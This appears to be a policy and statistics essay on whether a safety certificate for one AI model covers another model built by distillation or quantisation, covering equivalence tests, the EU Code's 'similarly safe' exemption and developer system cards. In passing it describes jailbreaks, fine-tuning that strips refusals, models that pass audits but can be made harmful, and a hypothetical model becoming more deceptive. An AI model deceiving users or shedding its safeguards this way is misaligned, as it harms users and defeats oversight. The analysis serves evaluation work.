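# Scope of a safety certification when the model was produced by a different method

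## What a safety certificate covers

Developers, outside auditors and government bodies test AI models for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour. A safety certificate, in the broad sense, is any audit finding, evaluation result or formal approval that others use as evidence that a model is safe in some stated respect. Each certificate is based on a particular test of a particular model, and its scope is the range of models and situations to which the result validly applies. It is hard to tell whether that scope includes a model that behaves like the tested one but was produced by a different method.

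Suppose a company trains a language model, A, from scratch. An auditor sends A 1,000 harmful requests, and A refuses 97.0% of them. A second company then makes a smaller model, B, by distillation, which means it collects A's answers to many prompts and trains B to reproduce them. The auditor draws another 1,000 requests from the same pool, and B refuses 96.5%. B's maker now wants to rely on A's certificate and skip the rest of the audit, which raises the question of whether A's result covers B. Here A is the reference model, the one whose result someone wants to reuse, and B is the candidate model.

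### How two models come to differ

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Pre-training largely determines these weights by teaching the model to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in a vast body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on example requests paired with good answers.

Preference training comes after that and uses judgements about answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers labelled good or bad instead of pairs. A developer can do any of this with less computing power by using a low-rank adapter, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones that add a correction to them.

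Distillation trains a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. The student can have a different architecture and does not need to be trained on the teacher's training data. Quantisation stores a finished model's weights at lower numerical precision, such as 4 bits each instead of 16, so that the model needs fewer computing resources to run.

Model A may have learned to refuse from thousands of human judgements about which requests are dangerous. Model B learned to refuse only from A's refusals. Their test scores are nearly the same, but they differ in construction (architecture, starting weights, data, training methods and their order).

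### The parts of a certificate

A usable certificate has four parts: a claim, an exact model, a test procedure and the conditions of use.

"A is safe" is too vague to test, unlike "A refuses at least 95% of requests for help with weapons." A single overall safety score is more specific than the first statement but less specific than the second. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks and found that they measure different abilities. It also warns that a model can raise its average score by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones.

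*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) divides every safety claim into two parts. The first is that the configuration evaluated had a certain property, and the second is that people who later use the system under that name are reaching the same configuration. The paper calls a claim "bound" when the second part holds and "unbound" when later parties have no way to recover what the evaluators tested. A configuration includes the weights, the system prompt (the provider's standing instructions), any search or retrieval tools, the filters, the sampling settings and the hardware. An unbound claim may still be true of the configuration that was tested, even though nobody can now identify it. A's claim clearly does not refer to B, which has its own weights, so extending the claim to B requires a separate argument that the two are equivalent.

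The certificate should include the test procedure because it can change the score more than the model does. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested five models on benchmark questions that were identical except for being in multiple-choice or open-ended form, and measured safety shifted by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two forms also used different scoring methods, so the shift reflects the whole protocol and doesn't show that the models themselves became safer or less safe. If A's 97.0% and B's 96.5% came from different protocols, the half-point gap between them would therefore be meaningless.

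Developers often wrap a model in a scaffold, which is software that calls the model repeatedly, splits up tasks or gives it tools, and this can change the model's measured safety. Gringras tested six models directly and through three scaffolds. Map-reduce, a scaffold that breaks a question into parts and recombines the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 points overall. On a benchmark for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points under map-reduce, while Llama 4 gained 18.8. Much of the overall drop seems to come from the scaffold removing the multiple-choice options, so the drop is partly a measurement error. Even so, a match between two models in direct use is weak evidence that they will match inside a scaffold. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that, for agents, one result on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) does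 not automatically carry over to other tools and settings.

Conditions also change after the test, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that every audit finding state its assumptions and validity conditions, and lapse automatically once a key assumption fails.

### What a certificate can attach to

A safety certificate might apply to a fixed set of weights, a training recipe, a developer's management process or observed behaviour. Whether it covers a model produced by a different method depends a good deal on which of these was certified.

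If a safety certificate for model A attaches to its weights, it covers one file. The auditor can compute a hash of the file, a short string that changes if any part of the file changes, and anyone with a copy can check it. The certificate does not cover model B, which was produced by a different method. It also does not cover a 4-bit copy of A, however closely the copy's behavior matches, or A itself after even the smallest repair.

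A certificate for a training recipe covers whatever the recipe yields. This can work for ordinary software with reproducible builds, where the same source code always produces an identical file. Training runs are seldom reproducible in this way because they involve random choices. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives a small example using GPTQ and AWQ, two quantisation methods that calibrate the compressed model on a sample of text. Changing only which texts were in the sample reversed which method did better in 5 of 8 comparisons. So a recipe determines less about the resulting model than one might hope. This certificate doesn't cover B either, because B wasn't made by A's recipe, but it would cover a retrained A that nobody had tested.

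A finding about the management process covers how a company secures its models, who can stop a release, and how the company decides what is safe enough. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should assess whole companies, not only single models, because risk arises from software, hardware and governance together, and because a model can do harm inside a company that never releases it. Such a finding could plausibly apply to a distilled model that A's own developer made under the same controls. It does not apply to B, which another firm made, and it does not show what any given model will do.

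Of the four, only observed behaviour offers a serious argument for covering B, because a behavioural certificate would cover any model that acts the same. Whether it covers B then depends on what "the same" means and how much testing it takes to show it. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a related category, the "similarly safe" model.

### Why finding no difference is not showing equivalence

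An ordinary significance test measures how surprising a gap of half a point would be if A and B really refused at the same rate. Here it would not be surprising (p is about 0.53), so B's maker might report that the audit "found no difference". *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) describes this as one of the most widespread misreadings in science. A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the sample was too small to reveal one. An auditor who sent each model only ten prompts would almost never get a significant result.

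Showing equivalence reverses the usual burden of proof, because the auditor assumes the models differ until the data show otherwise. Only an infinite sample could establish exact equality, as *Through the looking glass*, a guide to clinical trials, points out. The auditor therefore fixes an equivalence margin in advance, which is the largest difference between the models that will count as not mattering. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), which Lakens (2017) sets out for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. The first tests the hypothesis that B refuses less often than A by at least the margin, and the second tests the hypothesis that B refuses more often by at least the margin. If the auditor can reject both hypotheses at the 5% level, they may call the models equivalent within that margin. Checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside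 the margin always gives the same result.

For A and B, the standard error of the difference is √(0.97 × 0.03/1,000 + 0.965 × 0.035/1,000), or about 0.79 points. The 90% interval is the observed 0.5 points plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, or about −0.8 to 1.8. This interval fits inside ±2 points but not ±1 point, so B passes at the wider margin and fails at the narrower one. The results for the same two refusal rates with other sample sizes are as follows.

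| Prompts per model | 90% interval (points) | Within ±2? | Within ±1? | Significant difference at 5%? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | −2.4 to 3.4 | no | no | no |
| 1,000 | −0.8 to 1.8 | yes | no | no |
| 10,000 | 0.1 to 0.9 | yes | yes | yes |

With 200 prompts, the auditor finds no difference between the models but can't show that they are equivalent either. With 10,000, the auditor detects a difference and can also show that the models are equivalent within a point. Gringras reports a similar result for two of the scaffolds it tested. Each lowered pooled safety by 0.8 points, a statistically significant drop that was still within the ±2-point margin registered before the experiment.

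Narrow margins require large samples. Even if A and B both had a true refusal rate of 97%, the auditor would need roughly 5,000 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing at a 1-point margin, and halving the margin would quadruple that number.

The margin has to be chosen on non-statistical grounds. Tomek and colleagues offer no universal rule because the choice depends on what follows from acting on the result, and they ask researchers to state the margin prominently and justify it. Lakens suggests that psychologists with nothing better to go on use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. This would be a bad default for a safety certificate, because the size of the audit budget would then determine how much extra harm is tolerable. Margins can also look tighter than they are. Because A complies with 3% of harmful requests, a 2-point margin could admit a candidate that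 complies with almost 5%, or about two-thirds more failures.

Published claims of equivalence mostly skip all this. Singh audited 16 statements by researchers and companies that a compressed model was as good as its original. None of them declared a numerical margin in advance. (The audit concerned the evidence offered, and Singh does not call any of the claims false.)

A failed on 30 requests and B on 35, but they may have failed on different kinds of request, which no margin on the overall rate can catch. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public records. The share of questions that only one of the two models answered correctly was typically about five times the difference in their overall scores. In 145 of the comparisons the overall scores were identical, but in 128 of those the two models got different questions right.

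If both models answer the same questions, the auditor can measure this disagreement directly and use it in the equivalence test, which usually means the test needs far fewer questions. For MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, Singh puts the requirement at 2,164 questions for a 2-point margin and 8,656 for a 1-point margin. I would treat these as minimums, because they are based on a true difference of zero, and the planning formula in Lakens, which accounts for the test failing at either end of the margin, would raise the first figure to about 3,000.

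### When the test finds no failures

Even if B had refused every request, it could still have failures too rare to show up in the test. If a model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If a model has no failures in 3,000 prompts, we can therefore be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. A service that receives a million such prompts a day could still produce up to 1,000 failures daily without contradicting the test.

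The rule holds only for prompts drawn from the same distribution as the test set, so it doesn't cover an attacker who keeps trying new wordings until one works. The bound is also looser for any subset of the prompts. If only 60 of the 3,000 prompts concerned nerve agents, the bound for nerve agents is 5%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to patients of one age or sex.

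A report of zero failures is reliable only if the search for them was thorough. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which covers medical evidence, tells reviewers to ask how thorough the detection methods were before they accept a report of no harm. In tests of a language model, the equivalent of the detection method is the grader that decides what counts as a refusal. Gringras found that replacing an AI judge with a simple keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

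### Two starting positions

Some people think a safety certificate should depend only on how a model behaves. They argue that a model does harm only through its outputs, and that a correct refusal protects the public just as well if the model learned it by copying. Outsiders can check behaviour themselves, whereas records of how a model was built come mostly from developers, who have reasons to present their products favourably. A good training method also guarantees little if the same method can produce different models. On this view, once B has passed the same tests at a strict margin, also requiring records of how it was built burdens its developer over a difference that nobody has shown to matter. If the tests are too weak, the auditor should improve them.

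Others would judge how a model was made as well as the model itself. Any test samples only a tiny part of what a model might do, so confidence about the rest must come from other evidence. For A, some of it comes from knowing the data, the safety training and the checks made during development, whereas B's maker can point only to copied answers. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main public repository. They use the term "hidden heritage" for the influence that passes from one model to another through distillation and machine-written training data. Developers rarely disclose this influence in any standard form, so people who build on the resulting model cannot tell where its refusals came from. The paper proposes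 a safety card that ranks provenance above benchmark scores, but concedes that developers would be reporting on themselves. Models that behave alike can also differ internally. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (2026) describes models that looked the same as safe ones in every static audit but could be made harmful by a small internal intervention.

Someone who judges by behaviour can answer that such an intervention is just another test, which the auditor should run on both A and B. I think this usefully narrows the dispute to whether, once two models have matched on the best available tests, knowing how each was produced should still change what we expect of them in situations the tests didn't cover. That question is partly empirical. Researchers can study it with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known bad behaviour, by instilling the same behaviour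 through several methods and running the same audit on each model.

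## The European test for a similarly safe model

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. A company can show that it meets those duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the whole Code, and xAI has signed only this chapter.

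Appendix 2 of the chapter lets a signatory skip part of the work on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The signatory applies the test to each systemic risk separately and must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A model could therefore count as similarly safe for manipulation but still need all of the work for cyberattacks.

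The test matters only if the candidate is a model with systemic risk. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps). A small distilled model may fall below that threshold, and then its maker normally has none of the chapter's duties and needs no exemption. The chairs who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would be covered. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. If they are right, many more companies will have a reason to use the test.

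### What can serve as a reference model

A model can qualify as a reference model if its provider placed it on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025. Otherwise, the provider must have completed the full risk assessment, judged the risks acceptable and sent a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In a full assessment, the provider identifies the risks, tests and models each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again.

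Qualifying by date is much easier. The Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, so a model can serve as a reference before anyone has assessed it under the Code. The drafters may have reasoned that wide use with no sign of serious harm is a kind of test. Such use provides some evidence about common harms but much weaker evidence about rare catastrophic ones.

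The signatory must also have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's architecture, capabilities, propensities (what it tends to do), affordances (such as the tools it can use) and safety mitigations. The Code presumes this visibility for the signatory's own models. For another company's model, the Code does so only if the signatory has everything it would need to carry out the full assessment itself, including the weights.

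This is a serious obstacle for the second company in the earlier example, which made B by collecting A's answers and has never seen A's weights or safety training records. The presumption isn't the only way to show visibility, so the company could still try to prove that it knows enough about A, but A's answers would be a poor basis for that proof. Even a company that downloads a model with public weights may lack the training and testing records that a full assessment needs.

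Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable. A serious incident could provide such grounds even if the model's paperwork is complete.

Appendix 2 does not explicitly ban using a model that passed by comparison as the reference for the next one, but the better reading is that such a model cannot be a reference, at least if it came out after the chapter. A newer reference must have completed the full assessment, and the appendix elsewhere treats the exempted steps as missing parts of that assessment. Without this limit, small allowances could add up. If each model could be one point more dangerous than the last on some test, the tenth to pass by comparison could be ten points worse than the only model that outsiders had examined.

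### The three conditions for the candidate

The candidate has to meet a condition about risk scenarios, one about benchmark scores and one about known differences.

To meet the scenario condition, the signatory must work out how the candidate might cause the harm in question and not reasonably foresee any scenario that is materially different from those for the reference model. Suppose the reference model is available only through the signatory's own servers, but the signatory plans to publish the weights of the candidate, which is small enough to run on a laptop. Attackers could then remove the candidate's safeguards in private. This is a new scenario, so the candidate fails however similar its answers are to the reference model's. If both models stay on the same servers with the same tools, the condition is easy to meet.

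For the benchmark condition, the signatory runs relevant "light-weight benchmarks", and the candidate must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, "within a negligible margin of error". The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk. These benchmarks evidently measure dangerous abilities, so a higher score suggests more risk. A new flagship model that clearly outperforms its predecessor will usually fail, so the test suits cheaper versions, small updates and models weaker than the reference.

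The wording fits a refusal test badly. Model A refused 97.0% of harmful requests and B refused 96.5%. Under a literal reading, B passes because its score is lower, even though it is the less cautious model. It makes more sense to compare how often each model complied and ask whether B's excess of half a percentage point is negligible. This fits the chapter's recitals, which call for reading its provisions in light of their purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

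The test needs some margin, because without one nearly every exact copy would fail. If two identical models took ten independent benchmarks, random variation would give the candidate the higher score about half the time on each. Ignoring ties, the chance that it scored no higher on any of the ten would be (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

But the Code does not give a number for this margin, and "margin of error" could mean two things with opposite effects. Suppose both models score around 60% on a test of dangerous knowledge, and the signatory treats the two runs as independent samples. Then the one-sided 95% error on the difference between their scores is 1.645 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4/n), where n is the number of questions.

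| Questions | One-sided error (points) |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 11.4 |
| 500 | 5.1 |
| 5,000 | 1.6 |

On one reading, the candidate passes if its excess is smaller than this error. A provider that used only 100 questions could then accept a gap of 11 points, so a worse test would be easier to pass. On the other reading, the candidate must pass the equivalence test described earlier, but in a one-sided version, because being less dangerous is acceptable. With a margin of 2 points, a candidate with the same score as the reference model would pass with 5,000 questions and fail with 500.

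The rest of the chapter supports the second reading. Signatories must allow for uncertainty, including measurement error and missing information about the reference model, by adding "a sufficiently wide safety margin". They must also follow the chapter's general evaluation rules when they run the benchmarks. Those rules call for scientific rigour, for which the glossary suggests adequate sample sizes and measures of statistical power. They also call for elicitation, which means making a serious effort to bring out the most a model can do. "Light-weight" therefore can't mean a quick run with default settings. The provider still chooses the size of the safety margin.

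The condition about known differences covers what benchmark scores leave out. It requires that the models have no known difference, in characteristics such as architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safety mitigations, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in the risk. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased.

That list omits training method and training data, but the words "such as" leave room for them. The Model Report must describe how the company developed the model and how its training differs from that of the company's other models on the market, so the AI Office should learn that a candidate is distilled. Distillation disqualifies the candidate only if it could foreseeably raise the risk.

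The safety margin applies to known differences as well as to scores. Tightening a limit on a score is easy, but the Code does not explain how to add a margin to the statement "we know of no relevant difference". One reasonable approach would be to refuse the status whenever an important characteristic of either model is poorly understood.

### One version against one version

In most of the chapter, "model" covers a whole family of versions, including the most advanced, the most widely used and those with few or no safeguards. Under the glossary's exception for comparisons between models, the word means a single version.

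Suppose a company has three versions of its candidate model: a chatbot, an agent that can run code, and an internal version without refusal training. If the company shows that the chatbot matches the reference chatbot, it still can't conclude that the other two versions are similarly safe. The agent has different affordances, and an employee could misuse the internal version or a thief could steal it. The company needs a separate comparison for each version it wants to treat as similarly safe.

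Under this rule, it also matters which versions the company compares. A heavily filtered candidate could score lower than an unfiltered reference model only because it refuses to answer the benchmark questions. The elicitation rules should prevent this, since they require evaluators to look for refusals that artificially lower a capability score. Still, the comparison is much easier to trust when both versions have equivalent safeguards, tools and instructions, and when the company also compares the least safeguarded version of each model.

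### What the status buys

The most valuable benefit is the exemption from independent external evaluation under Appendix 3.5. A signatory normally has to bring in qualified outsiders to test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. The other benefits reduce what outsiders can see after release.

| Duty | What it normally involves | When the status removes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
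| External evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | Independent experts test the model as part of the full assessment | The model is similarly safe for the risk in question |
| Research access after release (Measure 3.5) | Outside evaluators get free access, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | The model is similarly safe for the risk in question |
| Six-monthly report (Measure 7.6) | The provider regularly updates the Model Report for its most capable models | The model is similarly safe for every identified risk |
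| Public summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | The provider publishes the main results and safeguards where this helps to assess or reduce risk | The model is similarly safe (the text does not specify for how many risks) |
| Public summary of the safety framework (Measure 10.2) | The provider publishes an outline of its company-wide procedures, also where this helps | All of the provider's models are similarly safe |

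The provider still has to identify and analyse the risks, run its own evaluations, decide whether the risks are acceptable, protect the weights and report serious incidents. It also has to send the AI Office a Model Report that explains how both the reference model and the candidate meet their conditions. Appendix 2 does not require the provider to wait for the Office's agreement before releasing the model.

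For this exemption, the Code requires a justification, which is less than proof, and one of the conditions is met when the provider knows of no relevant difference. Some summaries make the exemption sound stricter. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies, describes it as covering a model "already proven comparably safe".

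If a candidate's reference model loses its status, perhaps because an incident reveals an unacceptable risk, the signatory has six months to find another suitable reference. Otherwise, it must treat the candidate as subject to the whole chapter and complete every step it skipped. This is more lenient than the automatic lapse that Brundage and colleagues recommend.

Six months is a long time for a widely used model to rely on a comparison that no longer holds, but the grace period delays only the missing external work, and other duties still apply. In the glossary, "similar models" include both reference models and similarly safe models, and a serious incident involving a similar model is one example of a reason for updating a Model Report. An incident with A could therefore force B's provider to reconsider its justification well before the six months end. If the provider finds B's risks unacceptable,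 it has to fix them or restrict or withdraw the model.

### A distilled model with equal scores

Suppose that A's own developer makes B by distillation. A has been through the full assessment, including external evaluation, and both models are large enough to have systemic risk. The developer wants to treat B as similarly safe to A with respect to biological weapons risk. It offers both models through the same servers, with the same tools and filters, and they score equally on every relevant benchmark.

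Model A meets the requirements for a reference model. The developer has complete records of it, and nobody has found reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

B probably meets the scenario condition too. A malicious user would access it in the same way as A and could ask it for the same kinds of help. The developer should check whether B's lower running costs change this, since an attacker could afford many more attempts. Here we can assume that usage limits allow the same number of attempts on both models.

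The equal scores satisfy the benchmark condition if the tests were large enough, but they are weaker evidence than they look when the model is distilled. The developer trained B to reproduce A's answers, so a match shows that the training worked on questions like those in the benchmark. If the developer trained B on A's answers to the benchmark questions themselves, the result is almost useless as a test of anything else. The glossary lists keeping test data out of training as one way to show that an evaluation is valid.

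Whether B passes then depends almost entirely on the condition about known differences. The developer knows that B is smaller than A, has different starting weights and learned its refusals from A's answers, so the question is whether any of these differences could foreseeably raise the risk. The developer might argue that a smaller model with equal scores is unlikely to be more capable, that the filters are the same, and that B's refusals held up in testing. B passes if there is no evidence to the contrary.

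Suppose a researcher at the company then trains both models briefly on harmful examples. A keeps refusing for 1,000 training steps, while B stops refusing after 50. If outsiders can fine-tune the models, this is now a known difference that could materially increase the risk. B was just as fragile when it passed the test before the experiment, but it now fails unless a further safeguard makes up for the difference.

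The Code sets a minimum for what a provider must know. The developer must still test how well its safeguards withstand attacks, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks, to the extent that its case for B relies on those safeguards. It must also run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour. A developer that skipped such tests could hardly claim that the fragility was unforeseeable.

Differences that the required tests don't reveal are harder to deal with. B may have copied A's refusals in English but not in a language that was rare in the distillation data, or it may behave differently after hours of work as an agent. Until someone checks for them, such differences don't affect whether B meets the condition, unless the provider allows for them in its safety margin. Later sections describe experiments in which models with matched behaviour gave different results when audited.

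How much a provider must search to meet the condition depends on how "known" is read. A literal reading covers only what the provider actually knows, while a reading based on the chapter's purpose, which the recitals support, would also cover what a careful provider would have found out. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on a different part of the chapter, combines the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and the purpose of the rule. Under that method, a provider should not benefit from deliberately avoiding an obvious test, but it remains unclear how much more the provider must do.

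### Is it a good rule?

The first argument for the rule is that external evaluations take considerable time and resources. The chapter suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and external teams also need computing power, engineering support and information about the model. They may need access to its internal activations or to a version without safeguards. If a company had to arrange all this for each slightly cheaper version, it would probably release fewer updates or give evaluators less time with each one. Qualified evaluators are also scarce enough that the Code has a separate exemption for companies that search for them and find none.

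Repeating an external evaluation can add very little when a model is weaker than its predecessor in every relevant way and has the same safeguards. External evaluators would do better to spend their time on the next flagship model. Under the principle of proportionality in the recitals, scrutiny should match the risk, and signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate. Access to unprotected versions also creates security risks, which is a reason to grant it only when the results would be useful.

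This case is strong for small updates. The test is also more demanding than a comparison of scores, because a candidate model with equal scores can still fail because of its release plan, tools or safeguards.

The main objection to the exemption is that it removes a way of finding relevant differences between the models. A provider qualifies partly because it knows of no such difference. Once it qualifies, it no longer has to let independent evaluators look for one before release, give them free access afterwards or publish a summary that others could question. An error in the provider's judgement could then go unnoticed for a long time.

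The provider also makes most of the choices, including which benchmarks are relevant, what is negligible, how large the safety margin is and which differences matter. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues more broadly that the Office enforces rules using definitions that providers partly set, and that providers don't have to disclose decisions, such as when to stop testing, as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

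This criticism of Appendix 2 is only partly fair. A provider that uses the test must justify doing so in the Model Report, record its key decisions, and give those records to the Office on request. But the public sees none of this, and the Office needs enough skilled staff to challenge a technical argument. The drafting chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people.

A narrower exemption for distilled models would keep much of the saving. Instead of repeating the whole evaluation, the external evaluators who tested A could spend a few days comparing it with B, concentrating on attacks and situations that the distillation data did not cover. The Code doesn't require or prohibit this comparison, so a careful provider could arrange one.

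### Use and enforcement since August 2026

Very little public evidence shows whether any provider has relied on the test. A provider would make the claim in its Model Report, which goes to the AI Office, and would have no duty to publish a summary if the model qualified. A lack of public examples would therefore not show that no provider has used the test.

Companies could at least anticipate the option. METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template from a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has a section for similarly safe or safer models. METR offers the template as sample language and does not necessarily endorse every part, so the section isn't evidence that any company has claimed its model qualifies.

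OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the public summary of the company's safety framework under the Code and its framework under California law. The Code doesn't require a summary from a signatory whose models are all similarly safe, but California law requires publication anyway. Publication is therefore only weak evidence that OpenAI isn't using the Code's exemption, and OpenAI could still claim similarly safe status for individual models.

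The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, the Office used one set of requests to ask about security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The duties that similarly safe status can remove are external evaluation and access for outside evaluators after release, so a provider relying on that status would probably have had to explain this in its reply. The Commission has not named the recipients or published their answers.

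Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, has spoken more generally about giving companies guidance on evaluating their models and on the time this takes (Arab48 news report, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, October 2026). The Office does not appear to have explained publicly what counts as a negligible margin or how hard a provider must look for differences. It can demand documents and run its own evaluations, so its first dispute over a similarly safe model could settle much of this.

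### How other rules treat a changed model

The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, which accompany the Code, use computing power as an indicator of whether a change is large enough to create new duties. A company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵.

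This threshold is much easier to check than a list of characteristics, but it measures the computing power used, not how much the model's behaviour changes. A company might remove a model's refusals with 10²² operations, one six-thousandth of the original training, and stay far below the threshold. The rule also does not fit distillation well. B has its own weights, so it is more natural to treat it as a new model than as a modified A, and its maker would be judged by the computing power used for B.

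California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting operations used for later fine-tuning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. A new model needs a report even if it closely resembles an old one. The act sets no numerical threshold for substantial modification, but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to require disclosure. This involves much the same kind of judgement as the European test, except that the public can read the criteria.

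The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 counted a model as a frontier model if its developer had distilled it from one and spent more than $5 million on computing power to do so. The act could therefore have covered B because it was distilled from A, even if B fell below the threshold for models trained from scratch. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law and may have removed the distillation clause. As first passed, the act applied more scrutiny to a model if it was distilled from a powerful one, whereas under the European test a distilled model can receive less scrutiny because it resembles its parent.

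## How developers reuse results between models

Whether or not they claim the European exemption, developers have to decide at each release which earlier results still hold and which tests to run again. They record many of these decisions in system cards, the documents they publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. Anthropic published at least six system cards between 28 May and 22 September 2026. OpenAI sometimes covers several models in one card, or adds a new model to an existing card as an appendix.

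### What triggers a new assessment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company assesses catastrophic risks. Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report covering all its models, and each system card explains how a new model changes the latest report. Under version 3.3 of the policy, the company must publish a risk analysis if a new model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

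This trigger depends on capability and does not mention computing power, the size of a modification or the training method. The analysis must also cover the model's propensities, but a change in propensities alone does not make an analysis necessary. If Anthropic retrained a model by a new method and the model became more willing to deceive users but no more capable, the trigger would not require an analysis. Anthropic could still publish one voluntarily, and would normally describe a major release in a system card.

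The policy relied more on numerical thresholds in 2025, when it required a comprehensive assessment once a model reached four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last model to have one, or once six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, it judged that the model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4. It published an addendum to Opus 4's card and relied mainly on automated tests. The six-month rule guarded against many small upgrades adding up to a large one. The regular Risk Reports now partly serve that purpose.

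OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability with risks that OpenAI's existing safeguards report does not address. Its examples include new frontier models, important changes in how people can use an existing model (such as releasing its weights or allowing fine-tuning), and small updates or distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. A distilled model that was less cautious than its parent but no more capable would not fit the last example.

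Both companies test more than these triggers require. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a model from one of its less capable classes, reports that the model did not advance the company's capability frontier. Anthropic tested it anyway and found that its alignment risk (the risk that a model causes harm by pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Anthropic would have missed this increase if it had tested only models that advanced the frontier.

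### One model under two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, have the same weights. Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners who defend important software. Fable 5 went to the public with extra classifiers, programs that detect distillation attempts and requests about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Developers who use Fable 5 in their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

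A user who asks Fable 5 to write an exploit may get an answer from a different model. Mythos 5 scored far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests of exploit development, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8. The Mythos 5 result measures what the weights can do, while the Fable 5 result measures the whole system. Anthropic chose which configuration to evaluate based on the question being studied, and noted the choice for each test.

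| Result in the June card | What Anthropic tested | What it means for Fable 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber skills | Mythos 5, and Fable 5 with its classifiers on | Ordinary users get roughly Opus 4.8's abilities |
| Strength of the cyber safeguards | The classifiers, under attack by internal and external testers | Breaking them is extremely difficult but not impossible |
| Ability to help develop novel biological weapons | Mythos 5 | An attacker who defeated the safeguards could use this ability |
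| Resistance to prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads) | Mythos 5 | Anthropic extends the result to Fable 5 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | Mythos 5, with some extra runs on Fable 5 | Anthropic expects a similar level |

Anthropic argued in its launch post that Fable 5's alignment would be similar because the underlying model is the same. This is among the safest inferences of its kind, since the models don't differ in construction and the classifiers mostly act on a few subjects.

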